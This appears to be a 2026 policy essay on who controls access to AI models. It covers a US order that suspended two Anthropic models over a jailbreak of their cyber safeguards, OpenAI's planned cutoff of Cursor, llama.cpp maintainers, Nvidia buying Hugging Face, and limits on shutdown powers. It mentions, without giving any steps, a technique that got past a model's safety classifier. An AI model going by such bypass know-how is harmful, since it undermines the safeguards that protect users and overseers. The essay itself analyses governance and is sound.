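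In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal authority plausible because dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment with US interests could cover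 far more than a flaw in a model's cyber safeguards.

### What customers lost

Anthropic's customers lost access to its best public model though they had done nothing wrong. Some may not have realised they depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies build models into sales and programming tools, some of which switch to the newest version automatically. Marcus Burnside, a lawyer, advises companies to make sure they can change models without rebuilding their systems.

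The shutdown was an inconvenience for many customers, since most could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but it was a serious problem for those who needed Fable's extra ability. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working throughout. But models that fit on a home machine were roughly eight months to a year behind the frontier, so a local copy would have served mainly as a backup.

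Customers abroad were in a weaker position because they had no vote in the country whose government had cut them off. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that the order led to calls for more technological independence from the United States. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that people should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but European customers still lost access. China's draft export rules could give Beijing some similar power over future open-weight models, though not over copies people already have.

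William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. If he is right, repeated shutdowns would reduce American control over AI in the long run.

The partial restoration on 26 June is the strongest evidence for the concentration argument. From then until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, major American companies and government agencies could use Mythos 5, while the public could use neither model. Officials had decided who counted as trusted. This lasted only five days, but it resembles the arrangement that Howard predicts licensing would make permanent.

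### How well the government used its power

The order also supports the case for restriction. A government concerned about a model had it switched off worldwide in one evening, and its developer improved the safeguards within weeks. Nobody could have done this with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. If Fable 5 had been helping someone attack a power grid, the quick shutdown might have prevented great harm.

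It is much less clear whether this shutdown prevented any harm. Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could do it.

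If those tests are accurate, the technique added almost no risk. The order also took the models away from people who used them to defend software. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result, while the government did not explain its evidence in the letter. Officials might also have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others. Anthropic says that government researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong, which makes that fear look exaggerated in hindsight.

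The government's choice of target also raises doubts. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no apparent plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out that US and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

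Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes export controls as the fastest and "least answerable" tool available. Ten days before the June order, the White House had chosen a voluntary review system and ruled out mandatory licences. The order is therefore good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model quickly, but it gives little reason to expect that the government will choose the right model or moment.

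### OpenAI and Cursor

Companies can also withdraw access from one another's customers. Cursor, a programming tool, lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

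OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a means of competing and would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool.

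Developers could get around the cutoff by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor said OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of its traffic. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext (2026).

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it temporarily extended access instead. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add Astra, its most capable model. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger rules on how people may use the models, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

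Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, while Anthropic's customers had a few hours. Contracts and competition therefore restrained OpenAI more effectively than anything restrained the Commerce Department in June. But competition protects customers only while there are several good suppliers. A rule that removed open-weight models from the market would leave fewer suppliers, and the remaining companies are closely connected. For example, Anthropic, which offered to fill the gap in Cursor, reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

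### Who maintains the software for local models

Running a model at home avoids these suppliers, but it still depends on software that somebody must maintain. In an August 2026 study, Lee and colleagues examined who maintains llama.cpp, the main program for running models locally. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it.

The researchers collected 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They used the files each change altered to determine whether it concerned a type of chip, a model or another part of the program. They used email addresses and online profiles to identify each contributor's employer, and read company announcements, blogs and discussions to understand why companies took part.

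Independent contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. The study identifies three groups with growing influence:

| Group | What it influences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware makers | Which machines run models well | Nvidia's share of changes to Vulkan, software meant to work on any maker's graphics cards, rose from almost nothing to about half |
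| Model distributors | Where people find models and how they load them | Hugging Face staff added the script that converts its files for llama.cpp and a feature that downloads models directly from its site |
| Core maintainers | Which new models run, and how soon | They made 34.4% of the changes that support particular models, while the models' own developers made 6.7% |

One of Nvidia's changes to Vulkan added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other makers could follow. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads adapted their own software so that code written for Nvidia's cards would run on theirs.

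The core maintainers became full-time Hugging Face employees in February 2026. Early investors had given the project enough money to start but not enough to keep going indefinitely, and joining a larger company solved that problem. The program remained free for anyone to copy and modify.

Lee and colleagues show that control has shifted, but not that anyone has abused it. They acknowledge that counting changes does not measure how many people use a feature or how important it is, and that contributors' profiles are often incomplete. The influence they describe is much weaker than the power to switch off a hosted model. If Hugging Face stopped supporting a graphics card, existing copies of llama.cpp would keep working on it.

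Other programmers could also take the code and continue the project. They would have to support 17 kinds of hardware and 104 families of models, which would be difficult without a company's money. People who run models at home can therefore keep what they have, but they depend on a fairly small group for new models and devices.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face used to be valuable to competing companies partly because none of them controlled it. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD. It reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it did not want a dominant investor to influence its decisions.

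On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the whole company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web's report that month. The effects depend on whether Nvidia completes the deal and how it then behaves. If the deal closes, Nvidia, which makes the most widely used graphics cards for local AI, would also own the main site for downloading models and employ llama.cpp's core team.

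Nvidia would have a good reason to keep its promise, since people who download open-weight models often buy its chips to run them. It would have less reason to make those models run equally well on AMD or Apple machines. It could keep every model available and still favour its own cards by supporting new models on them first.

Lee and colleagues propose several remedies that would be more useful after the purchase. Regulators could require developers of large open-weight models to provide tested software for at least one type of hardware that doesn't use Nvidia's CUDA, and governments could pay independent maintainers. Either policy would do more to keep home users independent than a promise from the company that owns the distribution site.

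### One home machine against half a million chips

Even with independent software, a person at home has very little computing power compared with a leading AI company. Anthropic's reported payment to SpaceX of $1.25 billion a month would rent about 570,000 H100 chips running constantly, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. A customer this large would probably get a lower price and newer chips, so the table may understate the company's advantage.

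| Measure | One RTX 5090 gaming card | 570,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second | 210–419 | About 560 million |
| Memory | 32 GB | About 46 million GB |
| Copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | None | About 71,000 |

Matching those chips' arithmetic speed would take between 1.3 million and 2.7 million gaming cards. Each copy of the model could also run several agents at once, so a company might have hundreds of thousands of agents working on its next model.

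Millions of people own gaming cards, which together may have as much computing power as a large company, but it is difficult to use them together. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), a paper from the company Spheroid Labs, describes a way to divide a model into blocks that separate machines can train. Each machine needs to hold only its own block, and a coordinator combines the results.

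Toth and Oprisa tested the method on a small model that learned to predict Wikipedia text. On a single data-centre chip, the model reached an error score of 1.36, close to the 1.32 of a model trained in the usual way. But in a larger test over the public internet, the error fell only to 1.81.

They also simulated a network of slow and unreliable machines. When 86% of the machines' updates arrived in time, the model learned almost as well as when all of them arrived, but training took nearly five times as long. Quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived. These experiments are far too small to show that volunteers could train a leading model, and the company has a commercial interest in the method.

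Owning the hardware therefore protects people well against losing access, but it does little to offset the power of companies that train and run models on this scale. High memory prices also make the larger home machines too expensive for many people.

Universities, hospitals and smaller governments could do more to counterbalance the power of large companies. A server with eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model for a whole organisation, and a few thousand such servers with different owners would make it much harder for one company or government to control access. A ban on publishing weights would deny future models to these organisations too, and that is a stronger objection to the ban than the loss of computing power at home.

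### Limits on the people who restrict access

If governments are going to restrict access to AI, the law also needs to limit how they use that power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the June order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order let the government block models but did not include those protections.

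In June, there was no published standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic could not check the evidence against one. It has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first two.

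Written criteria would make it harder to punish one company for something its competitors' models can also do. But the companies that would have to follow these criteria are helping to write them. Comparing each jailbreak with existing tools also means that the baseline shifts as those tools change, as it does in other tests of marginal risk. An independent body would be better placed to set the thresholds and score the results.

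Courts can correct a bad decision, but often too late. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim".

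A judge ruled in Anthropic's favour in late August, about six months after its dispute with the Pentagon began. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she had already blocked the measures temporarily, and that a separate case over another rule was still pending in Washington. The ruling is good evidence that a company can win against the government, though Anthropic could afford a long lawsuit and most graphics card owners could not.

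The courts had little time to review the June order. A legal-technology company that used Anthropic's models sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. American courts also tend to defer to the government on exports and national security. A law could help by requiring officials to give a judge their evidence within a few days of issuing an emergency order.

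A law could require several people to approve a shutdown. Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials, and each has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one. If they decide independently, an unjustified order has just under a 1% chance of being approved, compared with 10% if one official decides alone.

This need not make a real emergency much harder to handle. If each official has a 90% chance of responding in time and approving a justified order, at least three of the five will do so about 99% of the time. But both results assume that the officials act independently. Five people whom the same president can dismiss might all approve the same bad order, so the group should include judges or people appointed by the opposition. It should also include other countries if the control is built into chips used worldwide.

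Expiry dates would have made little difference in June. If the order had expired after 14 days, customers would have regained access on 26 June instead of 1 July. Expiry dates would matter more for measures that officials have no urgent reason to end, such as the permanent ban on federal use of Anthropic's products.

An automatic expiry date suits an order restricting a hosted model, because the government can impose a new order if the danger continues. An expiry date is riskier for a ban on publishing a model's weights. If officials forgot to renew the ban and the developer published the weights, nobody could take them back. The deadline for such a ban should instead require a court or an independent panel to make a new decision, with the weights remaining private until it does.

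If a law required home computers to have a lock against running capable AI models, the lock would remain in every machine sold under that law even after the law expired. A later government could then start using it again.
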